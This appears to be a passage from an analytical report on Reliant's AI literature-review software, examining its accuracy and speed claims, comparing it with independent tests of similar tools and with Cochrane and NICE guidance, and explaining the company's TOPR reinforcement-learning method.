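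Schlegel and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning and "advanced agent engineering" can greatly improve general-purpose models. Their test can't show this, because Reliant's agent had a different underlying model from the GPT-4 system, extra training, document retrieval, its own prompts and a secret scoring method, and any of these could have caused the difference in results. Reliant could have tested whether the fine-tuning helped by running the same agent with the ordinary version of Llama. It had designed its 5,100 training examples to produce concise answers and fewer invented facts, so it isn't obvious that they would help a model recognise relevant studies.

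The test's stated aim was to assess chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Schlegel and colleagues reported no comparison of results with and without it.

It would also help to know how Reliant chose the cut-off, the score above which the agent kept an abstract. A lower cut-off keeps more relevant studies but also more irrelevant ones. If Reliant chose the cut-off after seeing the results, it could have guaranteed 100% recall by lowering the cut-off until all 50 relevant abstracts were included. Even then, ranking all 50 among the top 89 of 982 abstracts would be a good result. But a customer starting a new review has to choose a cut-off without knowing which studies are relevant.

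The test is decent evidence that Reliant's agent could screen one set of abstracts well and save a reviewer a lot of reading. It is weak evidence that the agent was better than a person, and even weaker evidence that Reliant's specialised training was the reason it did well.

### The data extraction test

Six months later, at ISPOR's European conference in Glasgow, Reliant presented a test of data extraction, *Ai-Augmented Data Extraction in Literature Reviews*. Three of its four authors were from Reliant, including Hermann (spelled "Herrmann" there) and Schlegel. The fourth, De Burgh, worked for MedScope Review Solutions, a firm in France.

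The design was sensible. The team fixed in advance which facts to extract, such as sample sizes and outcome measures. Tabular and human reviewers each extracted them, and the team compared both uncorrected first passes with a hand-checked set of answers.

De Burgh and colleagues calculated Tabular's accuracy but didn't publish the figure. They wrote that people typically get about 80–95% of entries right on a first pass and that Tabular "approaches this range", which, read literally, means it scored below 80%. Yet they also called its accuracy "comparable" to human reviewers' and concluded that AI extraction "can exceed" human accuracy on a first pass.

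These statements could all be true if Tabular did better than people on some kinds of facts and worse on others, or if it beat only the weakest reviewers. But De Burgh and colleagues gave no results that would show either, and they didn't report how many studies, facts and reviewers the test included. The human range may not come from the test, since "typically" suggests a general figure from elsewhere. The title describes the work as moving "toward" accuracy competitive with human performance, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion makes.

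A review that takes 20 facts from each of 50 studies has 1,000 entries in its table. Of these, 50 would be wrong at 95% accuracy, the top of that range, and 200 at 80%, the bottom. A drug company deciding how much checking to pay for would want to know which figure is closer to Tabular's performance.

De Burgh and colleagues gave more detail on the kinds of mistakes. People mostly made typing errors, left things out or interpreted the same detail differently from one study to the next. Tabular mostly had trouble with ambiguous wording and with entity resolution, working out whether two names refer to the same thing. For example, a drug may appear under a code in one paper and a brand name in another. Two papers may also report on the same patients, and if the software treats them as separate trials, the review counts those patients twice.

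A person and Tabular make different mistakes, so if they work separately, they might catch many of each other's. Software is unlikely to type 1,200 for 120, and an experienced analyst may know that two papers describe the same trial. This is a better argument for Tabular than the claim that it can outperform people, and it would hold even if Tabular's accuracy were slightly below the human range. De Burgh and colleagues didn't report how well the two did together.

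### Claims about speed and errors

Reliant made bolder claims in its marketing. When the company launched in August 2024, BetaKit cited claims from its website that Tabular could complete asset scans 4.8 times faster than a person working by hand and made 10 times fewer errors than the average analyst or general-purpose AI software. Tabular was then available only as a demonstration, and Reliant was still developing it with a few partners. After the sale to Cohere, Reliant still claimed on its website that it made 10 times fewer errors than "general tools", but the homepage no longer included the comparison with the average analyst or the 4.8-times speed claim.

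Neither of Reliant's published tests supports the claim that Tabular makes 10 times fewer errors than people. If people extract 80–95% of entries correctly, Tabular would need to extract 98–99.5% correctly. More than a year after the launch, De Burgh and colleagues wrote that it was approaching 80–95%.

The screening test doesn't support a tenfold advantage either. The agent missed none of the relevant abstracts but wrongly kept 39 irrelevant ones. If GPT-4's false-positive rate really was comparable, it made roughly 45 errors to the agent's 39, including six or seven missed relevant abstracts. The agent does much better when only missed abstracts are counted, but 50 relevant abstracts are too few to establish a tenfold advantage over even the junior analyst. For that, the agent would need a recall of 99.2%, and to show it with the same statistical confidence, it would have to find every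 one of about 460 relevant abstracts.

The tenfold figure may have come from a different comparison. In 2024 Inovia Capital, which had just invested in Reliant, wrote that ready-made models scored 75–90% on benchmarks (standard AI tests), while Reliant's system was "close to 99%" accurate on selected drug-industry tasks. Inovia named neither the benchmarks nor the tasks. A system that is 99% accurate makes one-tenth as many errors as one that is 90% accurate. If Reliant calculated its figure this way, which is only a guess, it was comparing scores on different tests.

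In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues define accuracy in screening as the share of all decisions to keep or reject a paper that were correct, and in extraction as the share of entries that match what people extracted. High screening accuracy can mean little when most papers are irrelevant. In Reliant's own test, 932 of the 982 abstracts were irrelevant, so a program that rejected every abstract would have been 95% accurate but would have found no relevant ones. The agent found every relevant abstract and was 96% accurate.

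Reliant also promised "99% precision and recall" on its website for automated processing combined with "expert annotation". An expert who checks every entry could bring many systems close to 99%, so the figure is weak evidence of Tabular's accuracy on its own. In the screening test, where the agent worked alone, its precision was 56%.

The claims about speed are more believable, though they differ greatly. In the launch announcement, Aaron Fleishman of Tola Capital, which had co-led Reliant's funding round, said the software could do "a day's worth of data wrangling" in 30 seconds, which is 960 times faster for an eight-hour day. At Reliant's figure of 4.8 times faster, the same work would take an hour and 40 minutes. Both could be true if Fleishman was describing only the computer's processing time, while Reliant's figure included the time an analyst spent setting up the task and checking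 the answers. In that case, 4.8 is the more useful number for a customer. Cohere used the more dramatic version when it announced the purchase, describing Reliant as "cutting hours of data wrangling to seconds".

A consultant at Hayden Consulting Group, quoted on Reliant's website, said Tabular had saved "a whole week of work" on a project. That fits the lower figure better, but companies choose which customers to quote. Reliant doesn't appear to have published how it measured the 4.8 figure, including how many scans it timed and whether the analysts checked the results.

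## Outside tests of AI literature reviews

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Tabular. The nearest thing is the data extraction test by De Burgh and colleagues, most of whom worked for Reliant. In late 2025, Cochrane invited developers to submit AI tools for a large trial and received 48 submissions. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* lists the nine shortlisted tools. Reliant's tool isn't among them, though the company may never have applied.

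Results from similar software are therefore the best available guide to Tabular. They can't establish how good Tabular itself is, but they give a fair idea of which parts of a review such software handles well.

### Four comparisons with human reviewers

Some of the least favorable results come from Services in Health Economics, a Belgian consultancy. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Generative AI for Literature Screening*, presented at ISPOR's European conference in November 2026, Dutt, Boelen and Dewilde repeated a review that people had already finished, in two ways. In the AI-only version, an unnamed tool wrote the search terms and selection rules, ran the search, and screened all the results. In the hybrid version, a researcher improved the search terms and rules, and people checked the studies that the tool kept.

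The original manual review found 87.5% of the relevant studies, the hybrid 67.5% and the AI-only version 30%. Dutt and colleagues counted 41 relevant studies, but these percentages match a total of 40, which would mean that the three methods found 35, 27 and 12. The AI-only version kept more irrelevant studies (17) than relevant ones.

People did best, but they still missed about five relevant studies that the AI versions found. An obvious weakness of the hybrid was that the tool could reject studies without anyone looking at them, so the researchers could remove studies it had wrongly included but couldn't restore relevant ones it had rejected.

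Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on five of their own reviews, using simple prompts that a researcher with no AI training could write. At each step, they gave the model the original reviewers' results from the previous step, so its mistakes couldn't accumulate. Its searches found 85% of the relevant studies. It then kept 80% of relevant abstracts but only 46% of relevant full papers.

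If GPT-5 Pro had done all three steps on its own, and its misses at each step were unrelated, it would have ended up with about 31% of the relevant studies (0.85 × 0.80 × 0.46). That is almost exactly the AI-only result in the Belgian test. The match is partly luck, since some abstracts that count as relevant belong to papers that reviewers later reject, but it suggests how a tool can look decent at most steps and still produce a poor review.

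A team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own system, otto-SR. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the team reported that otto-SR kept 96.7% of relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers, and rejected irrelevant ones about as reliably as they did. The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, and found 114 eligible studies, up from 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies were probably newer than the original reviews. After two people checked the data, the new results changed whether a finding was statistically significant in three reviews.

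Cao presented the work under the same title at ISPOR's conference in May 2026. He said that the 12 reviews took two days and called the performance "superhuman". Outsiders can't easily check this because the team had not released otto-SR to the public, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested only data extraction, but their study had the strongest design. In six ongoing reviews, they compared extraction by people alone with extraction by a version of Anthropic's Claude that a person then checked. The people judging accuracy didn't know which method had produced each entry. The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% of entries with AI and 2.7% without.

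| Study | Size | Relevant studies found | Extraction accuracy | Funder named in abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutt and colleagues | 1 review, 41 relevant studies | Manual 87.5%, hybrid 67.5%, AI-only 30% | Hybrid 52.9% | None |
| Pietrancosta and colleagues | 5 reviews | Search 85%, abstracts 80%, full papers 46% | AI 93% | None |
| Cao | Screening: 5 reviews, 32,357 records. Extraction: 7 reviews, 495 studies | AI 96.7%, human 81.7% | AI 93.1%, human 79.7% | None |
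| Gartlehner and colleagues | 6 reviews, 63 studies | Not tested | AI with human check 91.0%, human 89.0% | US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality; RTI International |

In 2024, RTI, the research institute that helped pay for the extraction study, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge, which sells AI review software. The study didn't test that company's product, but RTI has some interest in such tools doing well.

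### Tests of GPT-5 and of open models

A reviewer might use AI to rank abstracts instead of rejecting them, then read from the top and stop when the relevant ones run out. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tried this with GPT-5 on 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews. University of Alberta student awards funded the work.

GPT-5 put 79% of the main trial reports in the top 15% of its rankings. But it ranked a few so low that a reviewer would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find them all, and Sung and colleagues couldn't explain why. In Schlegel and colleagues' test, Reliant's agent ranked all 50 relevant abstracts in the top 9%, but that test covered only one review. With 25 reviews, a relevant study has many more chances to end up near the bottom.

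Other tests of the same generation of models went better. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, which covered infections around artificial joints, GPT-5 and two other models made the right screening decision nearly 90% of the time, for both abstracts and full papers. *Comparison of GPT 5 models for artificial intelligence AI assisted data extraction*, presented at ISPOR Europe in November 2026, reported high accuracy and few invented facts but still called for a person to check everything. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these recent tests describe models more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

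Tests of open models, which anyone can download, are more relevant to Reliant because it built on Llama. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, reviewers ran two later Llama models on their own computers. Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant abstracts and Llama 4 Scout found 80%, so the reviewers didn't let either model reject studies on its own.

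*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open models, without fine-tuning, on a review of 42,981 records about automating literature reviews. Spelling out the reasons for including and excluding a study raised the models' average score by 29% on a measure that gives more weight to recall than to precision. Combining the votes of several models then gave 100% recall on the test sample and cut the reading by about 90%, almost the same figures as Reliant's.

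Zabaleta and Lin picked that combination because it had perfect recall on the sample, so they needed to check it on other records. They reread 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had since rejected and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the models would have missed about 147 relevant records while finding 1,767, a recall of about 92%. The estimate is rough because they checked only 500 records, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 530. Reliant published no similar check of its agent on fresh records.

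### Vendors' own figures

Companies that sell review software usually report better results. Elicit, an American AI company, said in 2026 that its software kept 97% of relevant abstracts and 99.5% of relevant full papers. It also claimed 96% accuracy in extracting information about a study's methods, participants and treatments, but that figure doesn't cover the study's results, which drug companies need most.

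Elicit explained an earlier test in more detail. Its software kept 93.6% of the papers included in 58 published reviews. To find irrelevant papers, Elicit ran the same questions through another search engine and removed any results that a language model flagged as too relevant. That probably removed some of the papers that were hardest to reject. Elicit also used a language model to grade most of its extraction test, although it cited a German consultancy that had checked its extractions by hand and found 99.4% of them correct.

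To its credit, Nested Knowledge publishes a long list of tests, including some with poor results. But it describes its featured test as "independent", and that test appears to be the one by Grys, Kallmes and colleagues in *AI in Evidence Synthesis*. Two of the four authors worked for Nested Knowledge, and Kallmes is the company's chief executive. The other two came from Certara, a consultancy that had already made the product its main review tool.

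A 2026 case study, *Evaluating AI performance in systematic literature reviews for HEOR*, reports more mixed results for the same product. HEOR is health economics and outcomes research, the field in which many of Reliant's customers work. The researchers repeated a review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. The software kept 82–87% of relevant abstracts and extracted 73% of the data correctly. It identified only 17 of 61 relevant full papers, but it had no function for that step at the time, so the researchers improvised one.

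### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how many relevant studies human reviewers find. The human researchers in Cao's test found 81.7%, and people in one of the tests on Nested Knowledge's list found 75%. Elicit put the figure for two people working together at 98%, and the earlier estimate that a pair misses about 3% implies about 97%. Otto-SR found 96.7%, far more than the people it was tested against, but no more than these estimates for a pair.

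Developers can also set a tool to be more or less strict. In the SAGE study, GPT-5 Pro rejected 99% of the irrelevant full papers, but also more than half of the relevant ones. Kharawala and colleagues set up their system to avoid missing relevant papers, and it kept at least 99% of the relevant full papers. But it rejected only 6–22% of the irrelevant ones, so it saved the reviewers little reading.

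Some topics are harder than others. *PARIS* (2026) cites a test in which Delgado-Chaves and colleagues tried 18 language models on three reviews. The models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the criteria.

The accuracy of AI extraction depends on the kind of fact being extracted. Zabaleta and Lin's models got the publication year right 97% of the time, but even the best recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that people had recorded. Those papers were mostly about computing rather than drug trials, but medical reviews show a similar pattern. In the pancreatic cancer review, a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. In the Belgian test, the hybrid method gave the correct number of patients without side effects only 24% of the time. However, Dutt and colleagues assumed that the manual extraction was always right,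 so any human mistake would have counted against the AI.

Many tests also leave out the search. Reliant and Elicit both gave their software a set of papers to screen, so a trial that the search had missed couldn't count against it. Dutt and colleagues' AI-only version had to find the papers first. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored search and selection separately on published meta-analyses and found that systems that retrieved more of the right studies weren't necessarily better at selecting them. Two papers can be about the same drug and disease, but only one may have the right comparison group.

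Finally, a model's training data may contain the answers, because published reviews list the studies they include and the data covers a large part of the internet. This could inflate the results for otto-SR and Elicit, which were both tested against published reviews. The risk is lower in Gartlehner and colleagues' test, because the reviews weren't finished. The effect can't be large everywhere, since GPT-5 ranked some studies near the bottom even though the Cochrane reviews that included them were already public.

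### What 95% recall would mean

Suppose a company is reviewing a migraine drug with 40 relevant trials. Software with 95% recall would find 38 of them on average and miss two. If each trial independently has a 5% chance of being missed, the software would find all 40 only about one time in eight (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). About one time in three, it would miss three or more.

How much two missing trials matter depends on their size and results. In a hypothetical case, 38 of the 40 trials have 100 patients each and show that the drug prevents two headache days a month. The other two have 1,900 patients each and show no benefit. Weighted by number of patients, the 40 trials show an average benefit of one day a month, but the estimate doubles to two days if the software misses the two large trials.

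The 95% might also apply to only one step. Software with 95% recall at each step (searching, screening abstracts and screening full papers) would end up with about 34 of the 40 trials.

A human screener can catch many of the studies the software misses. If a person misses 13% of relevant studies, the software misses 5%, and their misses are unrelated, both would miss only 0.65% of relevant studies, or about one trial in every four reviews of this size. In practice, people and software probably struggle with some of the same papers. Two people who each miss 13% would together miss 1.7% if their misses were unrelated, but the measured figure is about 3%. A person can also catch the software's misses only by screening the studies it rejected, which didn't happen in the Belgian hybrid.

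### What evidence bodies accept

Cochrane lets its authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review. It adopted this position in November 2025 in a joint statement (Flemyng, 2025) with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also set standards for reviews. Under the statement, authors remain responsible for the result and must justify their choice of tool. They must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as whether a study is eligible or what data to take from it.

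The amount of human checking depends on the task and the kind of tool. Cochrane points authors to guidance from March 2026 that sorts uses of AI into five categories. In one category, authors may use the output directly if they allow for the tool's limitations. In another, a person normally has to read and correct the entire output. In a third, authors must test the tool within their own review and show that it performs well enough, for example as well as people do. The other two cover uses that are only exploratory and uses that aren't acceptable at all. Authors may use AI agents that search in response to an ordinary question, including Elicit's, to get a first sense of the literature but not for the formal search.

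Testing a tool within one review is hard because the review may have too few relevant studies to distinguish a good tool from one that did well by chance.

Cochrane is running its own trial to get better evidence, with funding from the Wellcome Trust. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and plans to compare them with people on 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, but doesn't appear to have released any by early December.

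According to Gartlehner's presentation, the trial will drop a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 95%. GPT-5 Pro's abstract screening in the SAGE study would have failed, because the upper end of its interval was 84%. Reliant's 50 out of 50 would have passed. For extraction, a tool must capture at least 90% of the data items. In Gartlehner's earlier study, the AI-assisted method captured 89.4% and people working without AI captured 86.5%, so both would have failed. The team based these limits on a survey of users' expectations.

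England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on paying for drugs, is more cautious. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) still listed NICE's 2024 statement, *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, as current guidance in February 2026. NICE says AI should add to human work, not replace it, with a "capable and informed human in the loop". Companies must declare any use of AI, explain why and how they used it, and present validation results. NICE also wants companies to discuss their plans with it in advance, and holds them accountable for everything they submit.

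NICE sets no minimum recall and doesn't require a person to repeat every step. In *How this position statement was developed*, NICE accepts that language models may be able to help with searching and screening, but calls their use for data extraction "less well established". NICE may become more permissive. Sonabend-Friend said that it was experimenting with AI for reviews that it updates continually, and listed a complete review without human intervention as one future possibility.

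Medicines regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug at all, and they rely mainly on the company's own trials. NICE cites guidance from the British medicines regulator and European bodies on using AI throughout a medicine's life. In NICE's summary, the company must ensure that its models, data and processing are fit for purpose and meet scientific and regulatory standards. This requirement makes the company responsible for the result but doesn't specify how much of the work a person has to check. De Burgh and colleagues called AI extraction "regulator-friendly" but didn't name a regulator that had accepted evidence prepared with Tabular.

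## Reliant's method for training language models

Only one public document, a paper from March 2025, appears to show in detail the skill in reinforcement learning that Woods praised to Hemmadi. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes TOPR, a method for training a language model on its own old answers, including the wrong ones, without damaging the model. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper later that year.

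### Learning from scored answers

A language model can give many different answers to the same question, each with some probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do, so researchers in that field see a language model as a policy for choosing answers.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is one of the simplest ways to improve a policy. The model answers a question, and a program scores the answer, for example +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's parameters to make a right answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. Each change follows the direction

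$$R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)$$

where τ is the answer, R(τ) is its score and π(τ) is the probability that the model gives it. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter to raise the quantity after it as fast as possible. A negative score reverses the direction.

REINFORCE was out of fashion when companies began training chatbots this way. Most early efforts copied OpenAI in using a more complicated method called PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that REINFORCE-style methods need less memory than the usual form of PPO because they don't need a separate model to predict scores.

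Reliant was building on Cohere's research more than a year before the purchase. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) helped revive REINFORCE for use with language models, and all eight authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, Cohere For AI. Le Roux and colleagues cited the paper both as evidence that REINFORCE is highly effective and as an example of the "naive" version they wanted to fix. They also divided by the length of the answer during training, a detail they took from another 2024 paper that shares at least three authors with *Back to Basics*.

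REINFORCE is an on-policy method, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced. Each update changes the model slightly, so those answers are discarded and the model generates new ones. In off-policy training, the answers come from elsewhere, such as another model or, most often, an older version of the same model.

Off-policy training is attractive because generating answers is slow. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes generation as the most time-consuming part of this kind of training. Suppose a batch of answers takes nine hours to generate and one hour to train on. Ten on-policy rounds would take 100 hours, but ten rounds on a single batch would take 19. Generating answers while training continues also makes the whole process two to three times faster, but the answers are always a little out of date.

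Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that scoring can also take minutes or hours if it depends on running code or asking a person. A company that pays experts to check facts about drug trials would have good reason to reuse each checked answer.

Some mismatch is hard to avoid even when nobody reuses answers on purpose. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), companies often generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same model.

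### Why old wrong answers do damage

Le Roux and colleagues show that continuing to apply the REINFORCE update to old answers works only when those answers are right.

With scores of +1 and −1, the naive method trains the model to increase the logarithm of each right answer's probability and decrease that of each wrong answer's. The gain from a right answer is limited, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, but the gain from a wrong answer is unlimited, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Cutting a wrong answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.02 adds 2.3 points, and so does every further tenfold cut, even after the model has practically stopped giving that answer.

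Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of mistakes that the model no longer makes. All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so this eventually damages the good answers too. This doesn't happen in on-policy training, because the model rarely produces answers that have very low probability, so training rarely lowers their probability further.

A standard correction is importance sampling, which resembles the way pollsters reweight a survey. If a poll includes twice as many young people as it should, the pollster gives each one half the usual weight. Importance sampling multiplies each answer's update by the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. On average, this gives the same update as on-policy training.

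However, individual ratios can vary widely. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the ratio for the whole answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token in a 200-token answer has become just 5% more probable, the ratio is about 17,000, and that answer can outweigh the rest of the batch. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) conclude in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the full correction is impractical for language models because the variance of the weights typically grows exponentially with the answer's length.

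Researchers had long dealt with this by capping the ratio, and Bellemare co-wrote a 2016 paper that did so in another kind of reinforcement learning. But a cap doesn't help with correct answers that the model has become unlikely to produce, because they get a tiny weight just when relearning them matters most.

### How TOPR weights each answer

TOPR uses the capped ratio for wrong answers only, and always gives right answers full weight. Its gradient is

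$$\nabla J(\pi)=\sum_{\text{right }\tau}\mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\;+\sum_{\text{wrong }\tau}\mu(\tau)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},\,1\right)R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)$$

- J(π) is the overall objective that training tries to increase, and ∇J(π) is the direction in which it changes the parameters.
- τ is one answer, and Σ adds up the contributions of all the right answers or all the wrong ones.
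- μ(τ) is the probability of the answer under the old model that generated it. Nobody has to calculate the first μ(τ) in each sum, because the old model produces its more probable answers more often anyway.
- π(τ) is the answer's probability under the model as it is now.
- R(τ) is the score, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones.
- min(π(τ)/μ(τ), 1) is the ratio of new to old probability, or 1 if the ratio is higher than that.
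- ∇ log π(τ) is the direction that makes the answer more probable, as in REINFORCE.

Suppose the old model gave a wrong answer with probability 0.2, and training has reduced this to 0.02. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.1, so TOPR pushes against the answer with a weight of 0.1, while the naive method still uses a weight of 1. If a right answer's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, perhaps as a side effect of training on other questions, TOPR gives it a weight of 1, while importance sampling gives it 0.1.

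The table adds two cases in which the answer has become twice as likely. It also includes PPO and supervised fine-tuning, which here means training only on the right answers.

| Answer | Old and new probability | Naive REINFORCE | Importance sampling | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO, 20% limit | TOPR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 0.2 → 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.2 → 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
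| Wrong | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whole answers have far lower probabilities than these in practice, but only the ratio affects the weight.

The shrinking weight removes the unlimited reward for making wrong answers less probable. Once a wrong answer is less probable than it was under the old model, TOPR's objective uses its probability instead of the logarithm of its probability. Lowering the probability from 0.2 to 0.02 gains the model 0.18, and lowering it further can gain at most another 0.02. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight of a wrong answer can shrink to zero. If the weight has any minimum above zero, the objective has no upper limit and the model will eventually break down.

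Supervised fine-tuning is also stable, since it ignores wrong answers. In an idealised case with scores of +1 and −1, unlimited data and a model that could give each answer any probability, supervised fine-tuning and TOPR would both produce a model that gave only right answers, in the same proportions as the old model did. Real training uses a limited sample and stops much earlier, so the model can still learn from wrong answers. Discarding them also wastes the computing used to produce them, especially on hard questions, where most answers are wrong.

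PPO handles old answers by limiting how far the model moves from the one that produced them. With the 20% limit that Le Roux and colleagues used, it stops learning from a right answer once that answer is 20% more probable than it was originally, and from a wrong answer once it is 20% less probable. This is sensible for a few updates between batches, but over a long run on old answers, PPO eventually has nothing left to learn from them.

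DPO, another popular method, trains a model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, to increase the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. It can do this while making the right answer less probable. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the wrong one's from 0.2 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 1 to 10, but the model gives the right answer half as often.

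### The mathematics tests

Le Roux and colleagues mostly trained Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. GSM8K, the easier of their two tests, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems. The model answered each of the 7,473 training problems 16 times, which produced about 120,000 answers. A program scored each answer +1 or −1, and the model trained on the full set once. The researchers then tested it on 1,319 new problems. For MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they generated 32 answers to each of 7,500 problems and tested on 500 others.

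On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved the model at first and then degraded it. By the end, most of the model's output was invalid because it lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program searched for. PPO barely improved the model. DPO did better than either but finished well below TOPR. Le Roux and colleagues plotted these results as curves and didn't give each method's final accuracy. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the share of problems that the model solved on its first try.

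Training only on right answers was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did. Much of TOPR's advantage came from hard questions that the model had almost never got right. This is good evidence that wrong answers are worth keeping in the training data.

The evidence for TOPR's exact formula is weaker. Importance sampling without a cap performed as well as TOPR under the default settings. The training software already limited the size of each update, and only about a third of the answers were wrong, so extreme ratios did little harm. To separate the two methods, the researchers raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened the limit on updates a hundredfold. TOPR still improved the model, but importance sampling increased the share of bad output from 12% before training to 31% by the end.

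Capping the ratio for right answers as well as wrong ones gave a slightly higher best score than TOPR on GSM8K, but it failed when right answers were scarce. TOPR's main advantage over these similar methods is therefore that it works better with poor settings and unbalanced data. This helps a small company that can't afford many failed training runs, but the benefit is smaller than the comparison with PPO and naive REINFORCE suggests.

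#### A model that checks answers

In the experiment closest to Reliant's business, Le Roux and colleagues trained a model to check solutions to math problems. Reliant's software similarly used extra models to help determine whether an answer was accurate. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama wrote 16 solutions to each MATH training problem and four checks of each solution. The researchers used these 480,000 examples to train the 8B model as a checker.

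Training raised the checker's accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9% and cut the share of its verdicts that the software couldn't read from 34.2% to 0.9%, so some of the improvement came from better formatting. If unreadable verdicts were counted as wrong, the checker's accuracy on readable verdicts rose from about 50% to about 72%, which means its judgment improved by about 22 percentage points rather than 38.

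The checker also helped the system choose between answers. When the system produced 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, it was right 55.5% of the time. Giving more weight to solutions that the trained checker rated highly raised this to 61.5%. Doing the same with the untrained checker raised it only to 56.7%.

#### The balance of right and wrong answers

Many versions of REINFORCE subtract a fixed number, called the baseline, from every score. In on-policy training, this makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. Le Roux and colleagues found that in off-policy training, subtracting the baseline also changes how much right and wrong answers count.

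With a baseline of 0.7, for example, a right answer scores 0.3 and a wrong one −1.7. If half the answers are right, they now make up only 15% of the total weight (0.3 out of 2.0). In general, if p is the share of right answers and c is the baseline, their effective share is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

A baseline of −1 gives wrong answers a score of 0, which turns TOPR into supervised fine-tuning.

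The researchers tried many baselines on two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct answers and the other with 50%. With both sets, the model did best when the effective share of correct answers was about 10–20%, and markedly worse when it was above 50%. About two-thirds of the answers in their default data were correct, so TOPR could probably have done better in the main comparison.

A model learns best mainly from mistakes. One explanation Le Roux and colleagues give is that wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, so giving them more weight focuses training on what the model can't yet do. Training on right answers alone spends most of the effort on questions the model can already answer easily.

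Choosing the right mix of answers worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. The researchers generated 64 answers to each problem, kept only the first right one, and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. They called this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. Over several rounds of training on GSM8K, the model reached 79.6% accuracy with this method, compared with 75.4% with a random sample. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when the model produced so few right answers that training needed all of them.

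#### The claim to match a 70B model

Le Roux and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their methods allowed 8B models to match the performance of a 70B model. The small model in that comparison was a newer one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rather than Llama 3 8B, and DeepSeek had already trained it for reasoning. After further training with TOPR and Anna Karenina sampling, it slightly outperformed Llama 3 70B. Each model answered every question 16 times, and only its most common answer counted.

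The result is real but limited, because the small model had a better starting point and had been trained on problems of the same kind, while the large one was an older general-purpose model. The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from TOPR. It is still encouraging for a company like Reliant, since a small model that does one job well is much cheaper to run.

### Later research

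TOPR's results date from early 2025, and later researchers have mostly cited it as one of several ways to control importance weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) both list it alongside newer methods. Few studies compare TOPR with these methods directly, so most of the evidence about how well it holds up comes from tests of similar methods.

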